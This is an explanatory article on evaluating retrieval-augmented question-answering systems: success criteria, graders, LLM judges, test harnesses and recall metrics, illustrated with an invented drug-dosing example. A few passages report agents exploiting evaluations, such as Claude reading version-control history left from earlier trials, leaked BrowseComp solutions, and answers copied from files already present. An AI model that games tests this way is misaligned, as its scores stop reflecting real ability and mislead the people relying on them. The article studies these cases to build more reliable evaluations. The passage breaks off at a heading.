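# Evaluating grounded question-answering systems: success criteria, graders and the calibration of LLM judges

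## What is a grounded question-answering system, and what can be measured about its answers?

A grounded question-answering system is software that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents, called the corpus, and cites the passages its answers are based on. Lawyers use such systems to search case law, companies use them on their own manuals, and clinicians have tried them on treatment guidelines. The system first searches the corpus for relevant text, and then a language model writes an answer from that text, whereas a general chatbot answers from what its model learned in training. Readers can therefore check an answer against the passages it cites.

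Grounded question-answering systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for a search component joined to a text-generating model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAG has since become the default way to give a model knowledge that its training left out. A model's parameters don't contain a client's files or yesterday's news, and a model that works from memory alone invents answers and cannot point to the passage that supports a correct one. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) tested the same models on questions from a German surgical guideline, with and without the guideline's text. With the text, the rate of made-up content fell from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge, although accuracy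 rose mainly in the weaker models.

### From question to cited answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an assistant that answers staff questions from approved guidelines. One guideline covers zelmoprane, an invented medicine. Version 7, the current version, sets the adult maximum at 40 mg a day. Version 6, which it replaced, set the maximum at 60 mg a day and is still in the corpus.

Before any question arrives, the assistant's builders cut the guidelines into passages and store each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of zelmoprane for an adult, the software computes an embedding for the question, finds the few passages with the nearest embeddings, and pastes them into a prompt along with the question. The language model then writes an answer and cites a passage for each statement.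 If the passages do not contain the answer, the model should decline to answer.

*Evaluating Quality of Answers for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Garcia Hernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this basic kind at the payments company Visa. The system answered questions that employees had posted to an internal help channel, and its corpus was 18 PDF documents containing about 15 million tokens (word fragments). Other systems match keywords instead of embeddings, or match both.

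Outdated versions of documents are a particular risk at the search step. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to the question, so a retriever that compares only meaning has no basis for ranking the new one higher. The two zelmoprane guidelines present the same problem, because their dosing sentences may differ by a single number.

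In a fixed pipeline the designer sets the order of these steps, whereas in an agentic system the model decides during the run whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues treat this as the defining difference between the two. An agent may search six times for one question and once for the next, so the amount there is to inspect varies. In both cases the nurse receives either an answer with citations or a refusal.

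### Four properties of an answer

**Correctness** is whether the answer is true, or at least matches the accepted answer. Testers nearly always use the accepted answer, which somebody has to supply; Wang and colleagues took theirs from staff replies in the help channel. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, counts a response as incorrect if it contains any factual inaccuracy, but as correct if it is accurate and only partly addresses the question. The correct answer can also change over time; "60 mg" was correct only while version 6 was in force.

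**Support** is whether the cited passage backs the statement that cites it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives a test that is still useful. A statement passes if an ordinary reader would affirm it with "According to P" added in front, where P is the source. For example, "According to version 6, the maximum is 60 mg" passes. A statement can pass this test even if its source is wrong.

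The word "grounded" is ambiguous. In computer science it usually means faithful to the documents provided, whatever their quality. *Hallucination-Free?* uses it in a lawyer's sense, under which an answer is grounded only if it rests on the law that governs the question. An answer that faithfully reports version 6 would not be grounded in that sense. Using "support" in the narrow sense avoids the ambiguity, but requires a separate check of whether the source is current.

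**Completeness** is whether the answer contains the facts a good answer needs. For "What is the maximum daily dose for an adult?" one fact is enough. If the nurse asks how an adult should take zelmoprane, a good answer also needs the starting dose and the lower limit for patients with poor kidney function. Evaluators call such short facts nuggets, and commonly separate the vital ones from the merely useful ones.

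**Abstention** is declining to answer. Neither version of the guideline gives a maximum for children, so when the nurse asks for one, the assistant should reply that the guidelines do not cover it. The same reply to the adult question would be a failure, because the figure is in version 7. An abstention makes no claim about the medicine that a grader could check for correctness or support, so the grader has to check whether the corpus contained the answer. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, state the requirement as abstaining exactly when the question is unanswerable. The Visa rubric gives an admission of ignorance slightly more credit than an invented answer (2 versus 1 on a five-point scale), but both count as rejections when the scores are converted to accept or reject.

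### How the properties come apart

The pharmacy assistant could give any of these replies:

| Question | Reply | Correct | Supported | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult maximum? | "40 mg", citing version 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Adult maximum? | "60 mg", citing version 6 | no | yes | no |
| Adult maximum? | "40 mg", citing a passage on storage | yes | no | yes |
| How should an adult take it? | "At most 40 mg a day", citing version 7 | yes | yes | no |
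| Maximum for a child? | Declines | rightly abstains | – | – |
| Adult maximum? | Declines | wrongly abstains | – | – |

The "60 mg" reply is the most dangerous one in the table, because a nurse who follows the citation will find that figure in the source. *Hallucination-Free?* describes a similar error in law. One tool answered a question about abortion law by citing *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overturned. The paper describes such errors as potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because they are harder to spot.

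*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often an outdated document makes a model abandon a correct answer. The study used 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. Each model first answered the questions without documents, then repeated those it had answered correctly with one superseded document in the prompt. The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when a neutral heading gave only the document's year and the prompt did not say to trust it. An explicit instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. The neutral test used only about fifty questions per model, so its rates are imprecise.

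Two further results are relevant to the pharmacy. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they were deferring to both old and new text, though not equally, rather than simply reading the retrieved documents poorly. In a separate test on 50 reversals, dates alone changed the answers only modestly, but an explicit statement of when the old guidance stopped applying led the largest Qwen model to switch correctly in all 50 cases. Ahmed and colleagues studied models that had already learned the right answer in training, but a hospital's own guideline may not be in the training data, in which case the model has only the retrieved passages to rely on.

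Some systems do handle document versions well. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes an assistant that had several editions of a lung-disease guideline in its corpus and used the newest grouping scheme when asked for a treatment. The demonstration covers a few questions and gives no error rate.

A correct answer with a useless citation does less immediate harm. *Hallucination-Free?* gives the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of automatic citation measures, also treats a citation's failure to support an answer as distinct from factual error. The reader can't use such a citation to check the answer, which was the reason for building a grounded system. If the assistant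 reached "40 mg" by luck or from memory, the tester has also learned little about what it will do with the next medicine.

Even a supporting citation does not prove that the answer came from the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that learned the capital of Germany in training, gives it as the answer, and then finds a document that agrees. The answer is correct and the citation supports it, but the model did not use the document to produce it. Nobody can detect this from the finished answer. Tang and colleagues point to experiments that remove the evidence, or replace it with contradictory evidence, to see whether the answer changes.

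Support and completeness also diverge, and both have been measured across many systems. TREC, a yearly evaluation organised by the US standards institute NIST, gave research groups a shared corpus and long, many-sided questions, and asked for answers of at most 400 words with citations for each sentence. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIST's assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited and gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Completeness was the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully contained.

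The run (one system's full set of answers) with the best support averaged 0.84 on support but only 0.06 on completeness, the lowest of the twenty runs that assessors graded by hand for completeness. The most complete run scored 0.39 on completeness and 0.36 on support, and none of the six most complete runs scored above 0.43 on support. This may be because an answer that stays close to one or two passages is easy to support but leaves most of the question unanswered. The trade-off is not strict, since one run scored 0.09 on both. The comparison is rough because the completeness figures cover 22 questions and the support figures 17, but the difference in questions is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 0.84 and 0.06.

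Specialist medical assistants show a similar pattern, which a single quality score would hide. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* reports that liver specialists rated answers from LiVersa, a retrieval-based assistant for liver disease, as more accurate than those from some general-purpose models, but less comprehensive and less safe.

### Tasks, trials and graders

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms evaluators use for such tests. A *task* is one test case with its inputs and its success criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an answer passes. For the pharmacy, a task might consist of the nurse's question, a corpus that contains both versions, and the rule that the answer must give 40 mg and cite the dosing passage of version 7. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and testers run several because model output varies between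 trials.

The *transcript* is the complete record of a trial, including the searches, the retrieved passages and the final text. The *outcome* is what the system delivers or changes. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a system that only answers questions, the outcome is the answer with its citations. If the pharmacy assistant could also put a hold on an order above the limit, the outcome would include whether the hold exists, regardless of what the answer says.

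The *harness* is the software that runs the tasks, records what happens, applies the graders and adds up the results. A *grader* scores one property of the output, and there are three kinds:

- A code-based grader is a deterministic check, for example that the cited passage belongs to the version now in force.
- An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to grade, which can recognise the same fact in many different wordings.
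- A human grader, preferably an expert in the subject, is slow and expensive, and supplies the labels against which developers check the judge.

One answer usually needs several graders. Code can check a version number or a dose, but deciding whether a paragraph supports a loosely worded sentence generally takes an LLM judge or a person.

### False passes and false fails

Any grader can accept a bad answer, which is a *false pass*, or reject a good one, which is a *false fail*. Suppose a code-based grader searches the pharmacy assistant's reply for the string "40 mg". It will reject "40 milligrams", which is a false fail, and accept "the limit rose from 40 mg to 60 mg", which is a false pass. Anthropic reports a similar false fail from a published benchmark, where the grader penalised "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…".

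False fails can be numerous enough to change how systems rank. Arora and colleagues gave three models 100 short texts to label by sentiment and scored the replies by near-exact match. Llama-2-13b scored 0.58, while the other two scored 0.90 and 0.93. When they added a step that extracted the label from the surrounding words, the same Llama outputs scored 0.91. About a third of the model's answers had been correct but in a format the grader did not accept. False passes are harder to notice because people rarely question a good score. Arora and colleagues warn that a judge can produce one by passing a task that "looks complete" when the final state is missing or contradicts that impression.

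People make mistakes too. Ahmed and colleagues had two doctoral students independently label 200 model responses. The students disagreed on 48, and a third person had to decide those cases.

The two errors rarely have equally serious consequences. In the pharmacy, a false pass may send a 60 mg answer to a ward, while a false fail wastes a developer's afternoon or leads the hospital to drop a system that worked. Whether a verdict is an error depends on the property being tested. If a grader finds 60 mg in version 6 and passes the answer, the verdict is right when the criterion is support but a false pass when the criterion is correctness.

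## What makes a success criterion unambiguous?

A success criterion is unambiguous when different people who apply it to the same answer reach the same verdict. Under the test in Anthropic's January 2026 guide, two experts in the subject, working independently, should both pass an answer or both fail it. They should also be able to pass the task themselves.

Suppose the hospital pharmacy starts with the criterion "gives a helpful, accurate dose". One pharmacist passes the reply "at most 40 mg a day". Another fails it as unhelpful because it omits the lower limit for patients with poor kidney function. The criterion allows both readings. If the assistant's score later rises by five points, nobody can tell whether the assistant improved or the graders interpreted "helpful" more loosely.

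LLM judges also have trouble with broad terms such as "correctness", "completeness" and "honesty". In the Visa study, Wang and colleagues first told GPT-4 to grade for these three qualities. It graded partly by its own interpretation of them instead of by the accepted answer, and in one case gave a reply 4 out of 5 instead of 2. The final instructions tell the model to treat the accepted answer as definitive. Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example of a much more specific rule, under which an answer fails unless its first sentence mentions "Acme Inc." Any two people can apply that rule and reach the same grade, but it may not measure anything useful.

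### Running the two-expert test

The testers collect perhaps 40 replies from the assistant, including many borderline ones, since two people will agree about obvious successes under almost any criterion. Each expert receives the questions, the corpus and the written criterion, and marks every reply pass or fail without seeing the other's marks. Then they read the disagreements together.

Suppose the two pharmacists disagree on nine replies. Five of the replies omit the kidney limit, three give 40 mg but cite both versions of the guideline, and one was misgraded through inattention. To resolve the kidney cases, the question should specify an adult with normal kidney function. The criterion should also specify whether an extra citation matters, but the misgraded reply requires no change to the question or the criterion.

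After rewriting the criterion, the experts label a fresh sample, because people who have just argued about nine replies will agree on those nine whatever the new wording is. It also helps to bring in a third pharmacist who missed the discussion. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used a strict version of this check in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* when they repaired a benchmark of programming tasks. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, solved each task from the edited instruction alone, and the edit was kept only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The pharmacy can do the same by asking a colleague to answer the question from the corpus and then grading the reply.

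Even if two experts agree on all 40 replies in a small sample, their true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7% (the upper 95% confidence bound). Raw agreement also looks high when nearly every reply is good, so evaluators often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement.

Two experts can also agree and both be wrong, or agree on a rule that doesn't measure what matters. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that its model Opus 4.5 failed as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. The model clearly failed under the test's rule, but that was arguably the wrong result.

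### Where grounded answers become ambiguous

Some questions have several valid answers that don't conflict. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of the oldest bristlecone pine, whose location could be given as a peak, a state or a country. Either the question should name the level of detail it wants, or the criterion should list every acceptable answer. First drafts of such lists are rarely complete. The paper's dataset curators added missing answers in 56 cases and corrected wrong or outdated ones in 73.

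Listing alternative answers in a criterion does not work if they answer different readings of the question. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) builds test items whose wrong options would be correct under a similar reading. In the pharmacy, "maximum dose" could mean the largest single dose or the daily total. A criterion that accepted both would pass a reply that gave the nurse the wrong figure, so the question has to say "maximum daily dose".

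A criterion for a numerical answer needs a unit and a tolerance. The pharmacy can accept 40 mg, 40 milligrams and 0.04 g as the same amount, and it can allow no margin because the guideline prints the limit as an exact figure. If the assistant has to calculate a dose from body weight, both the question and the criterion need to state a rounding rule.

A correct answer can become wrong when a newer document replaces its source. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* excluded 321 of 2,000 questions because their answers change over time. A pharmacy can't exclude such questions, because an outdated limit is one of the errors it most needs to catch. Instead, it can freeze a copy of the corpus for the test, attach a date to each question, and require the answer to give the limit in force on that date.

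Conflicts between current documents need a decision from whoever owns the documents. *ConflictRAG* (2026) sorts conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion conflicts, and it is sensible to have a different rule for each. For a temporal conflict, the reply should use the version in force. If a ward protocol and the guideline are both current but give different limits, the hospital must decide which has authority or require the reply to report both. For a difference of expert opinion, the criterion can require the reply to attribute each view to its source.

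*PassiveQA* (2026) recommends asking the user for clarification when sources conflict. This works better for vague questions than for conflicting guidelines, because a nurse usually can't say which guideline is right. The paper's measure of conflict relies on passages having dissimilar embeddings, so it would miss the conflict between the near-identical dosing sentences in versions 6 and 7. Testers need another way to find such pairs.

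A question can rest on an unstated assumption. *PassiveQA* lists warning signs such as a question of four words or fewer, a pronoun with nothing to refer to, or a comparison with one side missing. "Can she have 50 mg?" leaves out the patient's age and whether 50 mg is a single dose. The tester can add the missing facts, or keep the question vague and require the assistant to ask for them. False assumptions need a separate check, so if the nurse writes "Since the limit is 60 mg, can I give 50?", a passing reply has to correct the limit.

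The last source of ambiguity is an answer that is true but not in the corpus. The assistant might correctly say that zelmoprane comes in 10 mg tablets, although no guideline mentions tablet sizes. One expert will pass the statement because it is true, and another will fail it because nothing in the corpus supports it. Grading correctness and support separately removes the disagreement. If the pharmacy wants to penalise outside knowledge, the assistant's instructions must also forbid it.

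### Rewriting "gives a helpful, accurate dose"

The repaired task asks, "What is the maximum daily dose of zelmoprane for an adult with normal kidney function?" The assistant's standing instructions tell it to answer from the guideline in force and to cite the passage behind each figure. Three pass/fail checks replace the old criterion, and a reply must pass all of them:

1. Amount: the reply gives 40 mg a day, in any equivalent unit, as the adult maximum.
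2. No rival amount: the reply presents no other amount as the current adult maximum.
3. Source: the reply cites the dosing passage of version 7 for the amount.

| Reply | Amount | No rival amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer: "40 mg a day", citing version 7's dosing passage | pass | pass | pass |
| Near miss: "40 mg a day, or 60 mg if symptoms persist", citing the same passage | pass | fail | pass |
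| "40 mg per dose", citing the same passage | fail | pass | pass |
| "40 mg a day", citing version 6's dosing passage | pass | pass | fail |
| "40 mg a day, reduced from 60 mg in version 6", citing version 7's dosing passage | pass | pass | pass |

A hurried grader using the old criterion might well pass the near miss, because it contains the right dose and sounds helpful. Each failing reply in the table fails exactly one check, so if a grader passes one, the tester knows which check to repair. The last reply tests for the opposite error, which is rejecting any reply that mentions 60 mg.

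Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, meaning a known good output that passes every grader. This shows that the task is solvable and that its graders don't conflict. Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference solution passes and an empty submission fails on all 642 tasks in their final set. For the pharmacy, the equivalents of an empty submission are a blank reply and a stock refusal, both of which should fail the adult question.

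Reference answers also contain mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) treats errors in the reference solution as one of four main classes of benchmark defect. Someone other than the author should therefore check the 40 mg figure against the guideline.

### Stating everything the grader checks

A grader should penalise an answer only for failing to do what the task asked. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding benchmarks, where hidden tests serve as the success criterion. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). This set of 89 command-line tasks had already been through human review and deliberate attempts to cheat it. They found faults in 28 tasks, and in 57% of those the instruction and the tests disagreed. One task asked the agent to optimise a database query, but its tests also required the database file to stay identical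 byte for byte, which the instruction didn't mention. When they re-tested 19 agents after all the repairs, some moved by as many as three places in the ranking, though the overall order changed little.

Dan and colleagues judged an unstated requirement to be the main fault in 141 of 731 tasks. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers reviewed 58 verdicts from an automated grader and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. All five wrong verdicts failed work that should have passed, on tasks whose descriptions left out details the grader required. Only one engineer rated each task, so the review can't show whether two engineers would have agreed on the 13 arguable verdicts.

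The share of broken tasks in a benchmark depends on what counts as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks in the same benchmark (66%), but for 223 of them the only task-specific change was to the grading files.

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), the auditor asks whether a competent person who reads only the prompt could reliably produce a passing solution, using the files provided and ordinary knowledge of the field. In the pharmacy example, that person has the question, the standing instructions and the corpus. Check 3 is fair only because the instructions call for a citation.

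Instructions can also state too much. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away details of the solution or the tests. Their engineers followed the rule that an instruction must state any behaviour the tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it. By that rule, the pharmacy should tell the assistant to use the guideline in force but not that this is version 7, because identifying the current version is the hard part of the task.

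### Tasks that no system passes

According to Anthropic, when a frontier model fails all of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken task rather than an incapable model. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts, but only a 0.6% chance of failing all of a hundred.

Dan and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction required the program to use the folder name when it could not read an application's name, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". No configuration had solved the task before the instruction was repaired to require dropping the extension. Afterwards, all five systems tested solved it. Of 27 instructions repaired, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier configuration had failed, and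 all the frontier systems now solve 15. However, auditors had already flagged these tasks as suspicious, so the figures don't show what share of all unsolved tasks are broken.

A score of zero can also reflect a real failure by the assistant. If the pharmacy's search step always ranks version 6 above version 7, the assistant may fail the adult question in all 100 attempts even though the task is working as intended. The reference answer helps to distinguish this case from a broken task. If version 7's dosing passage is in the corpus and the reference answer passes all three checks, the fault is probably in the assistant. If the passage was lost when the PDF was converted, the task is broken.

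### Testing both sides of a behaviour

A test suite needs cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Anthropic learned this while testing whether its Claude assistant searched the web at the right times. A suite made up only of questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

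The pharmacy's adult question needs the child question beside it, where the right response is to decline. Suppose that 90 of 100 test questions have an answer in the corpus. An assistant that never declines can score 90%, while failing every case in which it should have held back. Separate scores for the two groups expose this, whatever the mix of questions. (How much credit a refusal should earn is a further decision.)

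Pairs of test cases that differ in one fact are especially useful, because they show whether the assistant responds to that fact. For example, one case might say "adult" and the other "child". If the assistant can place holds on orders above a limit of 40 mg a day, it should hold an order for 41 mg but not one for exactly 40 mg.

### Grading faults at CORE-Bench and METR

In CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and must run the code and answer questions about the results. According to Anthropic's guide, Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%, then 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less constrained scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools). The benchmark team's fuller account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025), covers the two changes separately.

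The team first ran the model in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and got 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and it scored 78% under the original grading. Carlini also found grading errors. The team checked the model's answers on eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95% and left two failures, which the team considered genuine.

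Some of the eight tasks were underspecified, so the grader rejected valid interpretations. In others, it rejected rounded answers. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the usual formula gives roughly *m* ± 5*s*. If the code produces the same number every time, *s* is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer rounded to two decimal places fails.

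On these figures, the scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained and the grading and task repairs for 17, but this split is uncertain. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later tested the same model on a corrected version of the benchmark. It scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, which reduced the gap between scaffolds from 36 points to 8. The comparison is rough because the new version has only 39 tasks, ten of them new, and the two runs used different reasoning settings. It still suggests that some of Claude Code's apparent advantage depended on faults in the original tasks.

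The regrading also covered only answers that the grader had failed, so it could reveal false fails but not false passes. Nadgir and colleagues examined passes as well, and found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer that the agent could read from a file already in the folder. The public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists the Claude Code run at 77.78%, and at 95.5% "with manual validation", but gives no corrected figure for any other system. Comparing the 95.5% with another system's uncorrected score would unfairly favor Claude Code.

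METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set several tasks that asked agents to reach a stated score, but Anthropic reports that the grader required them to exceed it. An agent that stopped at the target therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept improving passed. Such an error adds noise and also biases the results against the models that follow instructions most closely.

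METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a wider clean-up of the suite. METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring had errors. The paper gives no separate figure for the threshold fault, so the published changes don't show how much that fault alone affected any model's result. The pharmacy could easily make the same mistake by writing "at most 40 mg" in the guideline and "less than 40" in the code, and the order for exactly 40 mg would reveal it.

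### Questions without a single verdict

Competent experts will disagree on some questions however carefully the tester words the criterion. Two pharmacists may read the same guideline and disagree about whether a frail 80-year-old should start zelmoprane at a reduced dose. Anthropic concedes that experts may disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive. One objection to the two-expert test is therefore that it favours questions with clear-cut answers and excludes much of what professionals ask.

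Splitting the criterion solves much of this problem. The pharmacists may disagree about the starting dose but still agree that a reply must stay below the 40 mg limit, cite version 7 and mention kidney function. The score can include those three checks without grading the recommendation itself.

Merging grades is a weaker remedy. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts gave the same score on a five-point scale for only 29.7% of answers, but agreed on 82.6% after the scores were merged into accept or reject. Some of that gain is due to chance, because GPT-4 rejected 77% of the answers and the humans 72%, and two graders rejecting at random at those rates would agree about 62% of the time. But the coarser scale also removes disputes that make no practical difference, such as whether a useless reply deserves 1 or 2.

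If the experts still disagree after reading each other's reasons, the tester can record both verdicts. Suppose both experts pass 150 of 200 replies, both fail 38, and they disagree on 12. The pass rate is then a range from 75% to 81%. If a rival system scores 78% on the same questions, the tester can't tell which system is better.

Dropping a contested question is sometimes right, such as when its wording can't be fixed or the answer wouldn't change what a nurse does. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 of their 731 tasks. But a suite that drops every contested question becomes easier than the work it represents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and reports that agents did worse on messier tasks. If the pharmacy drops questions because its experts couldn't agree, it should publish the number and subjects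 of those questions next to the score.

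## How is a test harness built, and how does it separate retrieval errors from answering errors?

A success criterion determines the grade of a single reply. To score the assistant as a whole, the pharmacy has to ask it hundreds of questions under the same conditions and save enough detail to explain each failure. A good harness does both and lets testers find out why a score changed between two runs.

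### Building the harness

The pharmacy builds the search index from its frozen copy of the corpus, including superseded guidelines, and nobody edits the index or the copy during the test. Otherwise a new guideline could change the score without any change to the assistant. When the hospital approves version 8, the testers can make a second snapshot, update the criteria and run the same assistant on both snapshots.

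Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, compared assistants that answer questions from 245 Korean policy reports. They froze the search indexes before asking any system a question. They also stored hashes of the corpus and the questions, which are short codes computed from the files that change if anyone alters them.

Questions, criteria and prompts need version numbers for the same reason, and dates help too. Khoeurn and colleagues last changed their system's prompts and rules on 14 September 2026, drafted the questions two weeks later, and froze them 45 minutes before the first run. This order makes it unlikely that they tuned the system to the test.

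During a trial, the assistant receives only the question from the test files, while the graders keep the reference answer and the list of needed passages. The harness logs each search, the ordered identifiers of the passages it returned, and the text that reached the model. A retrieved passage may not reach the model whole. Khoeurn and colleagues cut every passage at 1,400 characters, so a long table could lose its final rows.

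The graders run separately afterwards on the saved replies, so the testers can fix one grader and regrade old replies without rerunning the assistant. Running graders separately also lets the testers control what an LLM judge sees. Khoeurn and colleagues gave a judge the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of an internal checking stage and once without. The judge gave 95 answers the same correctness score both times, and the other five all scored higher with the record. The effect is small, but a judge grading the outcome doesn't need the record.

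The harness keeps one record for each question and trial, and computes averages only at the end. A record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Q17, version 3: maximum daily dose for an adult with normal kidney function |
| Corpus | snapshot 1 |
| Trial | 2 of 3 |
| Passages returned, in order | v6-dosing, v7-storage, v7-kidney, v7-dosing, v7-tablets |
| Reply | "60 mg a day", citing v6-dosing |
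| Checks (amount, no rival amount, source) | fail, fail, fail |

The assistant had the right passage in fourth place and used the outdated one in first place. An average score would not reveal this.

### When one trial affects another

Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier trials can raise or lower scores. In some of its internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version-control history from previous trials.

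If the pharmacy assistant puts a hold on an excessive order in trial 1 and nobody resets the ordering system, the grader will find that hold in trial 2 and pass the assistant even if it does nothing. Leftover state can also lower a score. If the conversation history carries over from a question about a child, the assistant may decline a question about an adult that follows. Trials that share hardware may also fail together, for example when a server runs out of memory. A tester who counts twenty such failures as independent will be far too confident that the assistant is weak.

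Testers cannot reset the live web between runs. The forum post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses an Anthropic finding that some commercial sites turn visitors' search queries into permanent pages, so agents in one run may leave traces that agents in a later run can find. Anthropic also corrected a published score for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, after an improved filter flagged 11 more unintended solutions. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of the 11, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

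*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing the web with a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. According to *CORE* (2026), a later study of search agents, the benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including some chosen because they look relevant but are not.

### Scoring the outcome and recording the path

Most graders score what the assistant delivered and ignore the steps it took. Anthropic found that tests which require a particular sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee. For example, a tester might expect the pharmacy assistant to search for "zelmoprane maximum dose" and then open version 7. A test that required this sequence would fail an assistant that first looked up which version is in force, even though that longer approach is arguably better.

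When a rule governs the steps an assistant takes, the harness has to check those steps as well as the answer. Suppose the assistant opens a patient's file that it has no permission to read, then answers "40 mg a day", citing version 7. The reply passes all three checks, and the breach shows up only in the log. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent similarly requires a call to the identity-verification tool as well as a completed refund. Such checks are less brittle if they specify only which events must or must not occur.

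The steps an agent takes can also invalidate its result, for example if it finds the answer key online. Otherwise, the log helps diagnose errors but doesn't affect the score.

### Recall at k

The usual measure of the search step is **recall at k**, the share of the passages a question needs that appear among the first k results:

recall at k = (needed passages in the first k results) ÷ (all needed passages)

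In the record above, the only passage needed is the dosing passage from version 7, which ranks fourth. Recall at 3 is therefore 0 and recall at 5 is 1. If a question needs two passages and the first five results contain one of them, its recall at 5 is 0.5. A system's recall at k is the average over all questions, and the most useful k is the number of passages the model receives.

Recall takes no account of the other results. It is 1 for Q17 at k = 5 even though a passage with an outdated dose ranked first. A second measure, reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first needed passage. For Q17 it is 1/4, which shows the low ranking but not the reason for it.

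Comparisons between systems also go wrong when their passages differ in length. Khoeurn and colleagues compared their own system, MARO, with LightRAG, which searches a graph of linked facts. LightRAG's recall at 5 was 0.147 and MARO's was 0.481. When everything returned was counted, LightRAG's recall was slightly higher, at 0.594 to MARO's 0.560, but it returned about 19,200 characters per question and MARO about 3,400. Within the first 3,000 characters, LightRAG's recall was 0.291 and MARO's was 0.517. Measuring recall within an equal amount of text shows that LightRAG found the evidence but returned much of it late in a long list.

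Measuring recall requires someone to list the passages needed to answer each question. Without such a list, a tester can ask a judge whether the retrieved text is enough. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. Their best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026), in *RAGVUE*, use a graded version in which a model splits the question into parts and the score is the share of parts that the retrieved passages cover.

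Neither measure suits the pharmacy without changes. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, version 6's dosing passage alone is sufficient for the adult question, because it supports the plausible answer "60 mg". The two versions together may be insufficient, because they contradict each other unless the text shows which is current. The pharmacy would have to check whether the passages are enough to identify the current limit.

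Cheaper judges can also be much less accurate. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to judge retrieval for questions that each need two Wikipedia passages. Its judgments gave a success rate of 26–31%, compared with 15–22% based on the annotated passages. Part of the gap may come from passages that were good enough but not annotated.

### The three tasks at TREC

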